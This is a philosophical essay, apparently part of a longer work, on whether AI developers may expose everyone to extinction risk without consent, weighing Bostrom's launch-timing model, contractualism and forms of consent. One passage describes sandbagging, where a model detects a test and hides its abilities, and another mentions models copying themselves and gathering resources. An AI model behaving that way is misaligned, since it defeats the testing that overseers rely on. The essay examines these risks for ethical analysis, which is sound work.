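The last row overstates the chance of death, because the survey question covered more than extinction, but the estimates still differ hugely. If LeCun is right, an American who accepts the risk of traffic has little reason to complain about her own risk of death from AI. If the superforecasters are right, AI adds about half the risk she already faces on the roads between now and 2100. If the median researcher is even roughly right, AI development exposes her to as much risk as centuries of traffic, which is above any plausible floor. So the exact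 position of the floor matters mainly if the optimists are right about the odds.

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors also set limits on risk, often as a yearly chance of death for one person. Some set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. But limits like these rely on most people surviving an accident, so that they can learn from it and tighten the rules.

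Aaronson suggested a different comparison in early 2023. ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. He asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until the harm reached, say, 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That test is sensible for products that injure people one at a time, but it can't work for extinction, because the death toll might stay close to zero until everyone died.

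### Showing that a risk is small

Whatever the right floor is, somebody has to show that the risk from AI development is below it. Physicists had to do something similar before the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying it.

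The physicists who checked whether the Trinity test could ignite the atmosphere had less evidence. They could at least calculate, although they wrote in their report that their work lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. To meet the standard applied to the collider, they would have had to find a natural explosion that was at least as hot and had left the air intact.

AI developers have neither a natural experiment nor a reliable theory. Häggström sees a similarity between the atomic report and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and said that the risks needed further research, but released the model anyway.

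Häggström gives two reasons why testing doesn't fill the gap. No finite number of tests can cover the situations that will arise once millions of people use a model, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A sufficiently clever model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Testers could then trust the results only if they already knew the model was honest, which is part of what they wanted to find out. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025, it was still studying sandbagging and had not made it one of the things it tested for.

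So a model's risk might be below the floor even though its developer can't prove it. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, as Häggström holds, AI development fails the test even if the optimists are right. This burden can't fall on every inventor, since nobody could have proved that the printing press wouldn't end civilisation. It seems fair to put it on AI companies because some of the people who run them, and many of the researchers who understand the technology best, say that the danger is real.

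### Taking risks with each other

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a rule that permits ordinary risks without setting a numerical threshold. Under this rule, people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of mutual risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The rule explains well why driving is permissible. The cyclist whom the woman endangers today may drive past her house tomorrow, both eat food delivered by lorry, and speed limits and driving tests keep the terms reasonably fair.

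A few AI companies are risking the life of a farmer who has never used a chatbot, and she imposes no comparable risk on them. She might benefit one day from a drug that an AI system helped to design, but the companies' owners and customers benefit now. If AI causes human extinction, she loses as much as they do. So the risk isn't mutual, and the arrangement isn't obviously to her advantage.

A developer can reply that the system should include earlier inventions as well as AI. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the internet. Nobody asked the farmer's grandparents to consent to vaccines or electricity, and she is much better off because other people were free to invent them. Perhaps AI continues a long-running arrangement in which everyone puts up with other people's inventions and most people gain.

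This is a good reply for most of what AI companies do, but it is much weaker for extinction risk, because the bargain depends on people surviving to keep it. People can regulate or replace an invention that turns out badly, and someone who loses from one technology may gain from the next, but none of this is possible after extinction. Also, if the farmer's advantage depends on the whole practice of AI development, then the risk to count is the total from every developer over many years.

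MacAskill and Mogensen use a case from Frances Kamm to argue against any rule of this kind. A town considers buying an ambulance with a computer that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause a greater number of patients to die. Everyone in town is as likely as anyone else to be a pedestrian and to need an ambulance, so the purchase improves everyone's chances of survival. It seems to satisfy Hansson's rule perfectly, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance.

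That verdict is open to doubt. Towns already run ambulances that speed through red lights and occasionally kill someone. Kamm's ambulance may be repellent because it runs down a person in plain sight, whereas an AI developer doesn't know whether anyone will die. If that is the reason, the case doesn't count for much against Hansson's rule as a test for AI.

Hansson's rule would still change the rights-based case, because it doesn't require anyone's permission. If governments made the companies share the benefits and cut the total danger to something like the level of other accepted risks, AI development could satisfy the rule without a vote. Anyone who adopts the rule to explain why driving is permissible has to accept that a pause could end once AI development met these conditions.

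### Paying for the damage

Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, took another approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people may impose some risks on others without permission, as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg must pay for the treatment and lost wages, but driving is still allowed. Nozick made an exception for harms that people would dread even if they knew they would be compensated, such as a violent assault. He thought a society could prohibit acts that spread this fear. This argument wouldn't secure a ban on AI, since a company could avoid spreading fear by hiding the danger.

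Compensation would work for many of the things that could go wrong, such as the Hugging Face break-in or dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. Nozick's rule fails for extinction, as McCarthy's does, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Making developers buy insurance wouldn't help. Insurers normally discourage dangerous behaviour by charging more for it, but they could sell cover against extinction for almost nothing because they would never have to settle a claim.

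A company could instead pay people before taking the risk. Suppose each person would accept $100 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the price rises in proportion to the risk. A 1% chance would cost $1 million per person, or $8,000 trillion for the whole world, which is many times the world's total wealth. Even LeCun's estimate of 0.01% would cost $80 trillion. The price might be lower for people who expect to gain from AI, but a company can't find out what they would accept without asking them. If it sets the price and sends everyone the money without asking, it has still taken the risk without permission.

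### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. In February 2023 he wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

Some readers took this for a forecast. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson distinguished the figure from his forecast, which was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". Both 2% figures may be out of date, since by late 2026 Aaronson described his position as updated for the reality of that year.

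In the legend, Faust bargains with his own soul. Aaronson is likewise free to accept a 2% chance of his own death for the sake of knowledge, but he can't accept a 2% chance of extinction without imposing the same risk on people whose Faust parameter is zero.

In Häggström's account, Aaronson instead accepts the 2% risk because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten to wipe it out. That reason is much easier to accept than a trade of lives for knowledge. If those other dangers carried a 5% chance of extinction, and AI removed them all while adding a 2% risk of its own, everyone would be safer.

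Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98ⁿ. This is about 82% after 10 releases and about 49% after 35, when extinction has become more likely than not.

This calculation assumes that each release carries a new 2% risk, given that the world has survived the earlier ones, but it doesn't require the releases to be independent. The 2% figure may be too high for a model only slightly better than one already in use, which probably adds little danger. Surviving a long series of ever stronger models would also be some evidence that the pessimists were wrong about how AI behaves. But the risk could also rise with each release as the models become more capable, and then the total risk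 would reach 50% sooner.

If someone accepts a total risk of 2% for all of AI development, an equal split among 35 releases allows each about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700. No company can keep the total within 2% on its own, because its rivals' releases add to the same total, and nobody is responsible for telling them all when the limit is reached.

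## Can large benefits justify the risk without consent?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes. That is about 62 million deaths a year, and a superintelligence that helped scientists cure every disease might prevent most of them. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur every 16 months. If launching a system with that risk today would end ordinary death, and the only alternative were a safe launch in two years, a consequentialist standard that counts all these deaths equally would favour launching today.

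The constraint against endangering people without their permission rules out this reasoning, just as it required the taxi driver to brake even though he was carrying a donor heart. But the driver had only one patient to save, and someone who agrees that he should have braked may still doubt that the constraint holds when the benefit is an end to disease.

### Constraints that give way

An *absolute* constraint holds however large the benefit of breaking it, so an absolute constraint against killing innocent people forbids killing one person to save a whole city. Many philosophers who believe in constraints can't accept that. Some of them adopt *threshold deontology*, the view that constraints hold only until the stakes pass some high level. Nozick, whose theory of rights is among the strictest in modern philosophy, left open whether people may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic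 moral horror".

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If saving a million people justifies killing one, it is odd that saving 999,999 doesn't. Still, saving 62 million lives a year would pass almost any threshold for killing one person.

AI developers put everyone at risk, though, and the benefit needed to justify killing surely rises with the number of victims. Otherwise a rule that lets people kill one person to save a million would also let them kill two million to save a million. The simplest fix is to require an act to save at least, say, 100 people for each one it kills. Suppose, generously, that a successful superintelligence would save every living person from an otherwise certain death. If *x* is the probability of extinction, a launch kills *x* × 8 billion people in expectation and saves (1 − *x*) × 8 billion. It therefore saves (1 − *x*)/*x* people for each one it kills.

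If the launch must save an expected 100 people for each one it kills, the risk can be at most about 1%, and if it must save 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% falls between these limits. At a 10% risk, the launch saves only nine people in expectation for each one it kills. So the chance of killing everyone raises the threshold, and since the benefit can't exceed saving everyone alive, a high enough risk will always fail to meet it.

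Counting years of life instead of lives changes the result greatly. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. The average person would then stand to gain 1,360 years or lose 40, and a ratio of 1,000 to one would allow a risk of about 3%. Believers in constraints have a reason to resist counting this way, because they don't usually think killing an 80-year-old is only a small fraction as wrong as killing a child. But they have to admit that centuries of healthy life are a far larger benefit than an ordinary rescue.

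### Rules about killing when nobody knows who will die

Anyone who prefers an absolute rule has to explain what it forbids when nobody knows whether an act will break it. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. The rule is never to kill an innocent person intentionally, but no one can tell whether he is trying to kill the ten or doesn't know they are there. If the slightest chance that he is innocent rules out shooting him, the rule forbids almost all use of force in defence of others, but if his innocence must be certain, the rule hardly ever applies.

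An absolutist might say that the rule applies once the chance of innocence reaches some level, perhaps 10%. Jackson and Smith object by adding a second skier. Suppose each skier threatens a different group of ten people and has an 8% chance of being innocent. Under this threshold, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%, so you may not shoot both, even though shooting both is just shooting one and then the other.

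Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, And Uncertainty*, answer Jackson and Smith by arguing that a constraint protects people one at a time. Each skier's own chance of being an innocent victim is 8% no matter how many others you shoot, so neither skier has a complaint under the rule.

This reply works for skiers because the risks fall on different people. But the same eight billion people face every AI release, and, as Häggström warned, a risk that looks acceptable for one release adds up over many. Anyone who thinks constraints protect individuals has to count the total risk, because each person bears all of it.

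### Justifying the risk to each person

When a threshold deontologist considers killing one person to save a city, the victim would gain nothing. With AI, the people at risk also stand to gain, so a developer might try to justify the risk to each person individually rather than relying on the total benefit.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on justification of this kind. Under *contractualism*, an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may reject a principle only because of what it would do to them personally, not because it lowers total wellbeing. Contractualism therefore requires saving Ann from a terminal illness over sparing other people a mild headache, whether there are ten headaches or ten billion. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, has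 to let Ann die if there are enough headaches.

Contractualism thus rules out some popular defences of AI. If a system were certain to kill one person, saving any number of other people time on their emails would not justify that death. A cure for a fatal disease is harder to dismiss, because a dying patient's claim to be saved may be about as strong as anyone's claim not to be killed.

But launching a superintelligence isn't certain to kill anyone, and contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint when an outcome is uncertain. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, discusses a virus that will kill a million children unless someone produces a vaccine. As Rüger retells it, there are three candidates:

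- The *crippling* vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with one leg permanently paralysed.
- The *risky* vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance that it does nothing. One child's luck has no bearing on another's.
- The *selective* vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed and is useless for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

*Ex post* contractualism evaluates a risk by its outcomes for people. With a million children, the risky vaccine is practically certain to fail somebody, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so this version favours the crippling vaccine. *Ex ante* contractualism evaluates a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A complaint about a 0.1% chance of death is then a thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death, and weaker than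 a complaint about losing the use of a leg, so the risky vaccine is preferable. This version still rules out the selective vaccine, because 1,000 known children would have no chance of survival.

Frick defends the ex ante version by considering one child, Ann. If death is worth 0, life with a paralysed leg 8, and full health 10, then the crippling vaccine gives Ann an expected value of 8 and the risky one 9.99. Anybody who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, the doctors can tell each child or her parents that they chose what was best for her. Frick concludes that if one option gives every person better prospects than any other option, people ought to choose it. Philosophers call this the *ex ante Pareto principle*.

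Scanlon first held the ex post view and later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article. Rüger rejects the argument but finds it "very seductive".

### Objections to both versions

Rüger asks what ex ante contractualism implies when the victim's identity is unknown. A villain has put 26 hostages into glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose where he shoots, or he kills all 26. If he shoots at the ordinary box, he kills the person inside. If he shoots at the 25 heavy boxes, the glass stops the bullets but splinters, and the hostages are permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale of 10.

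When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her under both versions of contractualism. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under ex ante contractualism, you should therefore let him shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make any difference. He also notes that 25 fairly minor injuries now outweigh a life, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid.

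If this objection is right, the ex ante version gives people less protection from AI developers. It would let a company cause a few deaths to give many people moderate benefits, as long as nobody could tell in advance who would die.

Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism has a different problem. Suppose that a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 1,000 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save about 20 lives. None of the 1,000 has as strong a complaint as Jones, so ex ante contractualism implies that we should rescue him. Frick thinks that this goes too far and that we also need other moral principles. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that the ex ante view may not provide a complete ethics of risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*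 adds that this view can't explain why the victims of everyday risky practices should receive compensation.

The ex post version, by contrast, forbids too much. If a whole country drives, someone will certainly die, and that person's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), Barbara Fried argues that contractualists who refuse to let numbers count would have to rule out all action if they applied their theory to ordinary risky conduct. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable, but accepts that it seems to forbid many valuable activities and tries to fix this.

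Two papers propose compromises. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* keeps the ex ante view but discounts complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk the evidence supports. That proposal would be hard to apply to AI, as would Stefánsson's ideal reasoner, because nobody has access to the objective risk.

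The stricter ex post version probably won't support a ban on AI development. Suppose Frick's risky vaccine had a 0.1% chance of failing all million children at once and otherwise worked for everyone. Each child's prospects would be the same as before, so the ex ante verdict would stay the same. The ex post verdict would become more lenient, because it was almost certain that some child would die and now it is 99.9% likely that none will. Rüger thinks a sensible ex post contractualist considers how likely serious complaints are to arise. If so, such a contractualist should find the all-or-nothing vaccine much easier to justify. Extinction is also an all-or-nothing risk, so the chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that any given person dies, and the two versions mostly agree.

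### Launch now or never

Ageing, like Frick's virus, will kill everybody if nobody acts. Bostrom models superintelligence as a vaccine with a much higher chance of failure, and calculates how high that chance can be before people are better off without superintelligence.

He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, and he considers people alive today. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He calls this conservative because superintelligence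 might also prevent accidents and infections.

The first version of the model allows only two choices, which are to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Otherwise it succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If medicine advanced much less, and people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

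Bostrom also considers the case where life becomes better as well as longer. The table shows the highest risk at which launching still improves the average person's prospects, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

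The model's case for accepting risk doesn't depend on gains as large as 1,400 years. In the model, a 10% risk of extinction is worth taking if a launch adds about four and a half years to the average remaining life, and a 1% risk is worth taking for an extra five months. Many sober people expect AI to improve medicine that much eventually. If only expected years of life mattered, and the alternative were never to build superintelligence, they would have to accept these risks.

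That proviso matters because the rights-based case is for a halt until people consent or the danger is gone, not for a permanent ban. Bostrom recognizes that a choice between launching and never launching is crude. In his later models, which allow time for safety work, delay is often the best option, though usually only a short one.

The model also treats the 1,400th year of life as worth as much as the 41st. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. He allows for this by giving extra years less and less weight, using a standard formula with a value from health economics. Applied to the launch-or-never choice, the formula lowers the two limits from 97% and 33% to about 93% and 26%. But someone whose attitude to risk fits the formula would still accept up to a 40% chance of death to double her remaining years.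 She would refuse the coin toss only because a 50% risk is slightly too high, and that doesn't sound like most people.

Häggström replied to the paper in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on his blog. He suspects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. He cites no survey, and people may well give bad answers to questions they have never thought about. Still, he is right that the model needs people's actual preferences, and that a value from health economics is a poor substitute for asking them.

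### The surgeon's patient

Bostrom uses the model to attack the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, which Russell, Yampolskiy and others have made. A person who plays Russian roulette is safe until she picks up the gun, but he says humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance each day that her heart will fail. The operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health.

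He is right that doing nothing isn't safe. The man who fires at the sleeping woman gives her no benefit even if she survives, whereas an AI company might save her from cancer. Anyone who argues for a pause without counting deaths from disease and old age is ignoring most of the deaths in the world.

But a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would probably give her 20 more years, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if the operation goes perfectly. Bostrom says the right choice depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much she cares about later years compared with sooner ones, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to come along. Patients differ on the first two, which is one reason doctors leave the decision to them. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and finds this shockingly elitist.

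Bostrom could answer that he was asking only what is in people's interest, not what anyone may do about it. He does write that his analysis doesn't on its own imply support for any policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way of escaping blame for a reckless recommendation. That seems harsh, since Bostrom states the working paper's limits on almost every page. But the surgery comparison encourages readers to conclude that launching is permissible, and it supports that conclusion only if the patient has agreed to the surgery.

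Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient arrives unconscious and will die before anyone can ask her. The 170,000 deaths a day are also an emergency for the people about to die, but most of the eight billion people AI would put at risk are conscious, able to answer and unlikely to die within the next few years, so there is time to ask them.

The surgery comparison also fails in a way that favours Bostrom. One patient can refuse an operation while another goes ahead with hers. Everyone would undergo superintelligence together, so a person who refuses the risk for herself also denies the cure to people who want it. This makes it much harder to say whose refusal should count, but it doesn't entitle AI developers to make the decision.

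### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. An online critic pointed out what follows if one takes this literally. Consider two deals:

- *The gamble*: there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years.
- *The cull*: 97% of people certainly die, and the other 3% live for another 1,400 years.

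Average life expectancy is 42 years under both the cull and the gamble, slightly better than 40, so both are worth taking under the launch-or-never model. Almost everyone would think the cull monstrous, as it would kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live for centuries. Yet the critic argues that the gamble is worse, because a failed gamble would leave nobody alive, while the cull would leave roughly as many people as lived on Earth 2,000 years ago, and they could have children. So anyone who gives even slight weight to the future should prefer the cull to the gamble, and anyone who finds the cull horrible should reject the gamble too.

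One reply is that the gamble, unlike the cull, gives everyone the same prospect. If people know who belongs to the 3%, the other 97% have nothing to gain from the cull, like the children whom Frick's selective vaccine can't help, and each of them can reject the deal. The critic tries to avoid this by choosing the survivors at random. Everyone then has a 3% chance of a long life under either deal. An ex ante contractualist can't distinguish the two deals by personal lifespan, which is another mark against the ex ante view.

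Bostrom has replied to the critic that the model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. And a random cull gives everyone an equal chance but leaves some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

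The point about equality is sound but limited. In the cull, the survivors live long because the others die, whereas in the gamble nobody gains from anyone else's death. That is a good reason to find the cull repellent in a way that the gamble isn't, but it doesn't make the gamble acceptable, since two wrongs can differ in kind. The point about letting technology advance is weaker, because developers build and launch these systems rather than merely allowing them to appear.

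The critic shows that the 97% limit depends on leaving out the future, but not that every gamble with AI is as bad as the cull. With a risk of 0.01%, the corresponding cull kills 800,000 people at random so that everyone else can live for centuries. That cull is still horrible, but many people would be less sure that the gamble is.

### What people want besides years

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out people who, like Häggström himself, care about future generations. Bostrom concludes that affection for other people mostly cancels out in his results. An old woman may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they may want an earlier one for her sake. But Bostrom considers only people alive today. If a woman hopes that her family, her language or her species will continue after her, nobody has an opposing wish that cancels hers.

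A contractualist can count this hope as a personal reason, because it is the woman's own concern and doesn't rely on any total of human happiness. To add it to the model, suppose she values humanity's survival after her death as much as *V* extra years of her own life, and that humanity would certainly survive without AI. A launch then improves her prospects only if the risk is below the years she would gain from a successful launch, divided by the sum of *V* and her lifespan after that launch.

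A parent who would die for her children probably has a large *V*. Suppose she would give up even a life of 1,400 years for humanity's survival, so that *V* is at least 1,400. The limit falls from 97% to about 49% for a gain of 1,360 years, and from 33% to about 1.4% for a gain of 20 years. If *V* is 100,000, the limit is about 1.3% even with the longer gain. So a fairly ordinary attachment to the future is enough to make a 10% risk unreasonable for someone who expects modest medical progress, but it takes a much stronger attachment for someone who expects to live 1,400 years.

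These limits assume that humanity would be safe without AI. If superintelligence would remove dangers larger than the one it creates, a woman who cares about her descendants has a reason to want it built. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because he thinks superintelligence would remove larger dangers.

### Must a contractualist accept the gamble?

If launching superintelligence now gave every person better prospects, by her own values, than any alternative, the ex ante Pareto principle would require launching it. An ex ante contractualist couldn't object that people hadn't been asked, because contractualism forbids what people could reasonably reject, and a person can be unreasonable in rejecting something that is good for her. So a supporter of the rights-based case can't rely on ex ante contractualism alone to defend a consent requirement.

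But the conditions are very demanding. Bostrom's 40 years is an average, and a baby with 75 years ahead of her has more to lose. If a launch would add 20 years to each life, her limit is about 21%, compared with 33% for the average person. Launching also has to be better than a pause that leads to a safer launch later, not just better than a permanent ban. This has to be true for people who long for 1,000 years of life, people who want about 80, and people who think only of their children. When an option is good for some people and bad for others, the Pareto principle doesn't settle whether to choose it, and a contractualist has to compare the strongest complaints on each side. A dying patient who would miss a cure because of a delay has a strong complaint.

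Someone who rejects the gamble can therefore often give a reason that an ex ante contractualist must take seriously. She can say that the calculation left out what she most wants to protect, or that she would rather wait until the odds improve. If the risk is as low as LeCun thinks, these reasons are weak. If it is near 10%, they are strong unless superintelligence would deliver the enormous gains in lifespan that Bostrom imagines.

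She can also object on grounds that don't depend on the odds. Frick's patients are children, and an adult who chooses a vaccine for a child should do what is best for the child, but a grown woman can decide for herself. Even if a company has calculated correctly that a launch would be good for her by her own values, it hasn't asked her. She may object to that, just as a patient could if she woke up to find that a stranger had successfully repaired her heart.

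Her objection would rule out too much if it applied to every beneficial risk that people haven't individually agreed to. Governments chlorinate drinking water and require childhood vaccinations, which very occasionally do serious harm, without needing each citizen's consent. But governments can claim the authority to decide for their citizens, who can vote them out. A surgeon has no such authority over a stranger, and neither does an AI company over the public.

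## What would count as consent from eight billion people, and has it been given?

A surgeon can ask a patient for permission to operate, but it is less clear how a company could get permission from everyone on Earth to build superintelligence. It might need a yes from each person or a majority vote, or perhaps it could point to the hundreds of millions of people who already use its products. In the third step of the rights-based case, supporters claim that humanity has not given permission. That is obviously true if permission requires a yes from each person, but supporters have to argue for it under looser definitions.

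### Asking each person

Doctors once expected patients to trust them, often on the grounds that "doctor knows best". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this gave way during the 20th century to the idea that patients should be in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls the voluntary consent of medical research subjects "absolutely essential". Such consent counts only if the person is fit to decide, understands what she is agreeing to, and is not being forced or deceived.

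In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong doubts that this standard could work for deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for instance by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nobody could get consent from every person, and some of the people who would live with the results aren't born yet. Scientists don't know enough about the effects to inform people properly, and someone who can't opt out can hardly agree voluntarily. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest comparison in the literature to deploying superhuman AI, because it would affect virtually everyone.

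All of this applies to AI too. Even if a company somehow asked everyone, and only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals.

Häggström borrows a dilemma about such refusals from Hansson. If each person can veto a project, hardly any project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that has made the world so much richer stops. If people have no veto, some face the risk against their will, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

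A supporter of the rights-based case could accept the veto only for extinction risks above some threshold. Bridges and railways don't threaten to kill everyone, so most technology would carry on as before. That seems to me a decent answer to the worry about progress.

If everyone has a veto, one person could prolong the pause out of spite, or because her religion forbids thinking machines, and everyone waiting for a cure would go without. She could also hold out for money, like the owner of the last field in the path of a nearly finished railway, who can demand a very high price. Among eight billion people, somebody would always refuse. The pause that supporters want "until people consent or the danger has gone" could therefore end only when the danger had gone.

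In an abstract listed on PhilArchive, the Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius argues that informed consent with a veto can have some uses in group decisions. A village of 200 people could easily decide this way whether to take part in a drug trial. It is much harder to imagine the whole world doing so unless each country held a veto, and then a refusal by Iceland's 400,000 people would count as much as one by India's 1.4 billion.

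Hansson has other objections to using informed consent outside medicine. One is that planners often can't say exactly whom a project will affect, but that isn't a problem here because extinction would affect everyone. Another is that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be helping to develop the alternatives. This objection applies well to AI, since someone who can only say yes or no to superintelligence can't ask instead for AI systems that design drugs and nothing smarter than that.

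### Consent by using a chatbot

People may have agreed without saying so. Wong uses *implied consent* to mean agreement inferred from how people behave in a similar situation. An AI company might infer it from the popularity of its products, or from the risks that people already accept on the roads.

Some philosophers similarly held that people consent to their government by not emigrating. David Hume replied in the 18th century that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

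Using a chatbot does not show whether someone accepts the risk of an AI catastrophe. If she stops, her risk of dying in one stays almost exactly the same, so even a woman who thinks nobody should ever have built these systems has good reason to keep using them for help with her emails. Nor has she been shown the risk. Asking for a recipe is not agreeing to whatever the company trains next, and people who have never used AI have not even asked for a recipe.

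American motorists accept roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal crash over a lifetime, and the argument from traffic is that they would therefore accept a 1% risk from AI. Wong objects that this kind of reasoning needs an objective measure of both risks and assumes that people apply the same values everywhere and never change them. Nobody has such a measure for AI, and a person may put up with dangers as a driver that she would vote against as a citizen. Wong adds that implied consent lets experts decide for everybody else. That may be its worst problem, since a company that infers the public's agreement from accident statistics hasn't consulted anyone.

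### What people would agree to

Under *hypothetical consent*, a decision is legitimate if people would agree to it in suitable conditions, whether or not anyone asks them. A version based on expected gain came up in the discussion of large benefits. In other versions, the conditions are an ideal world of fully rational people, as in John Rawls's theory of justice.

Wong reports an old objection to hypothetical consent, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin among others: people who would have agreed have not actually agreed, so it is unclear why the decision should bind them. One can answer that the imagined procedure is fair, but then its fairness justifies the decision, and one could appeal to that directly without mentioning consent.

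The ideal conditions are also hard to specify when a technology would change what human life is like. Rawls thought everyone needs certain things, such as freedom and income, whatever else they want. Wong doubts that a decision on geoengineering could rest on these alone, because people would judge it by their whole idea of a good life and a good society. People are even more likely to judge superintelligence that way. Some would love to live for 1,400 years, and others think a life with no end in sight would lose its point. It's hard to describe a fair hypothetical bargain that both groups would accept without deciding in advance which of them is being reasonable.

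### Majority rule

*Authorization* is permission for a whole group, given by a process with the right to bind its members, such as a vote or a legislature. Häggström asks for this kind of permission, in the form of "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population at large. That would take elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that the world had none of this, and no country seems to have held such an election since.

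Häggström also has a reason for wanting democratic consent that would hold even if nobody died. Successfully building superintelligence would probably severely disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks doing this to people without their clear democratic consent looks like an injustice. He therefore has grounds to object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence if nobody had voted for it, whereas the five-step argument no longer applies once the danger is gone.

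Some writers on geoengineering take a similar view. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong doesn't choose a model of consent, and argues that the choice depends on what sort of democracy you believe in. If you think people should take part directly in decisions, you will want their explicit consent, but if you think they should elect representatives, their acceptance of the institutions may be enough.

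Neither view settles whether a majority may risk the lives of a minority. If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi want to jump the bridge and the third doesn't, a two-to-one vote hardly seems to entitle the driver to risk her life to save five minutes, so he should brake or at least let her out.

Suppose instead that the same three people are in a lifeboat, short of water, and must either row for the coast through dangerous reefs or wait for a ship that may never come. Nobody can get out, the whole boat has to take one course, and waiting could kill them too. Here a vote seems fair, and the person who loses it has little to complain about.

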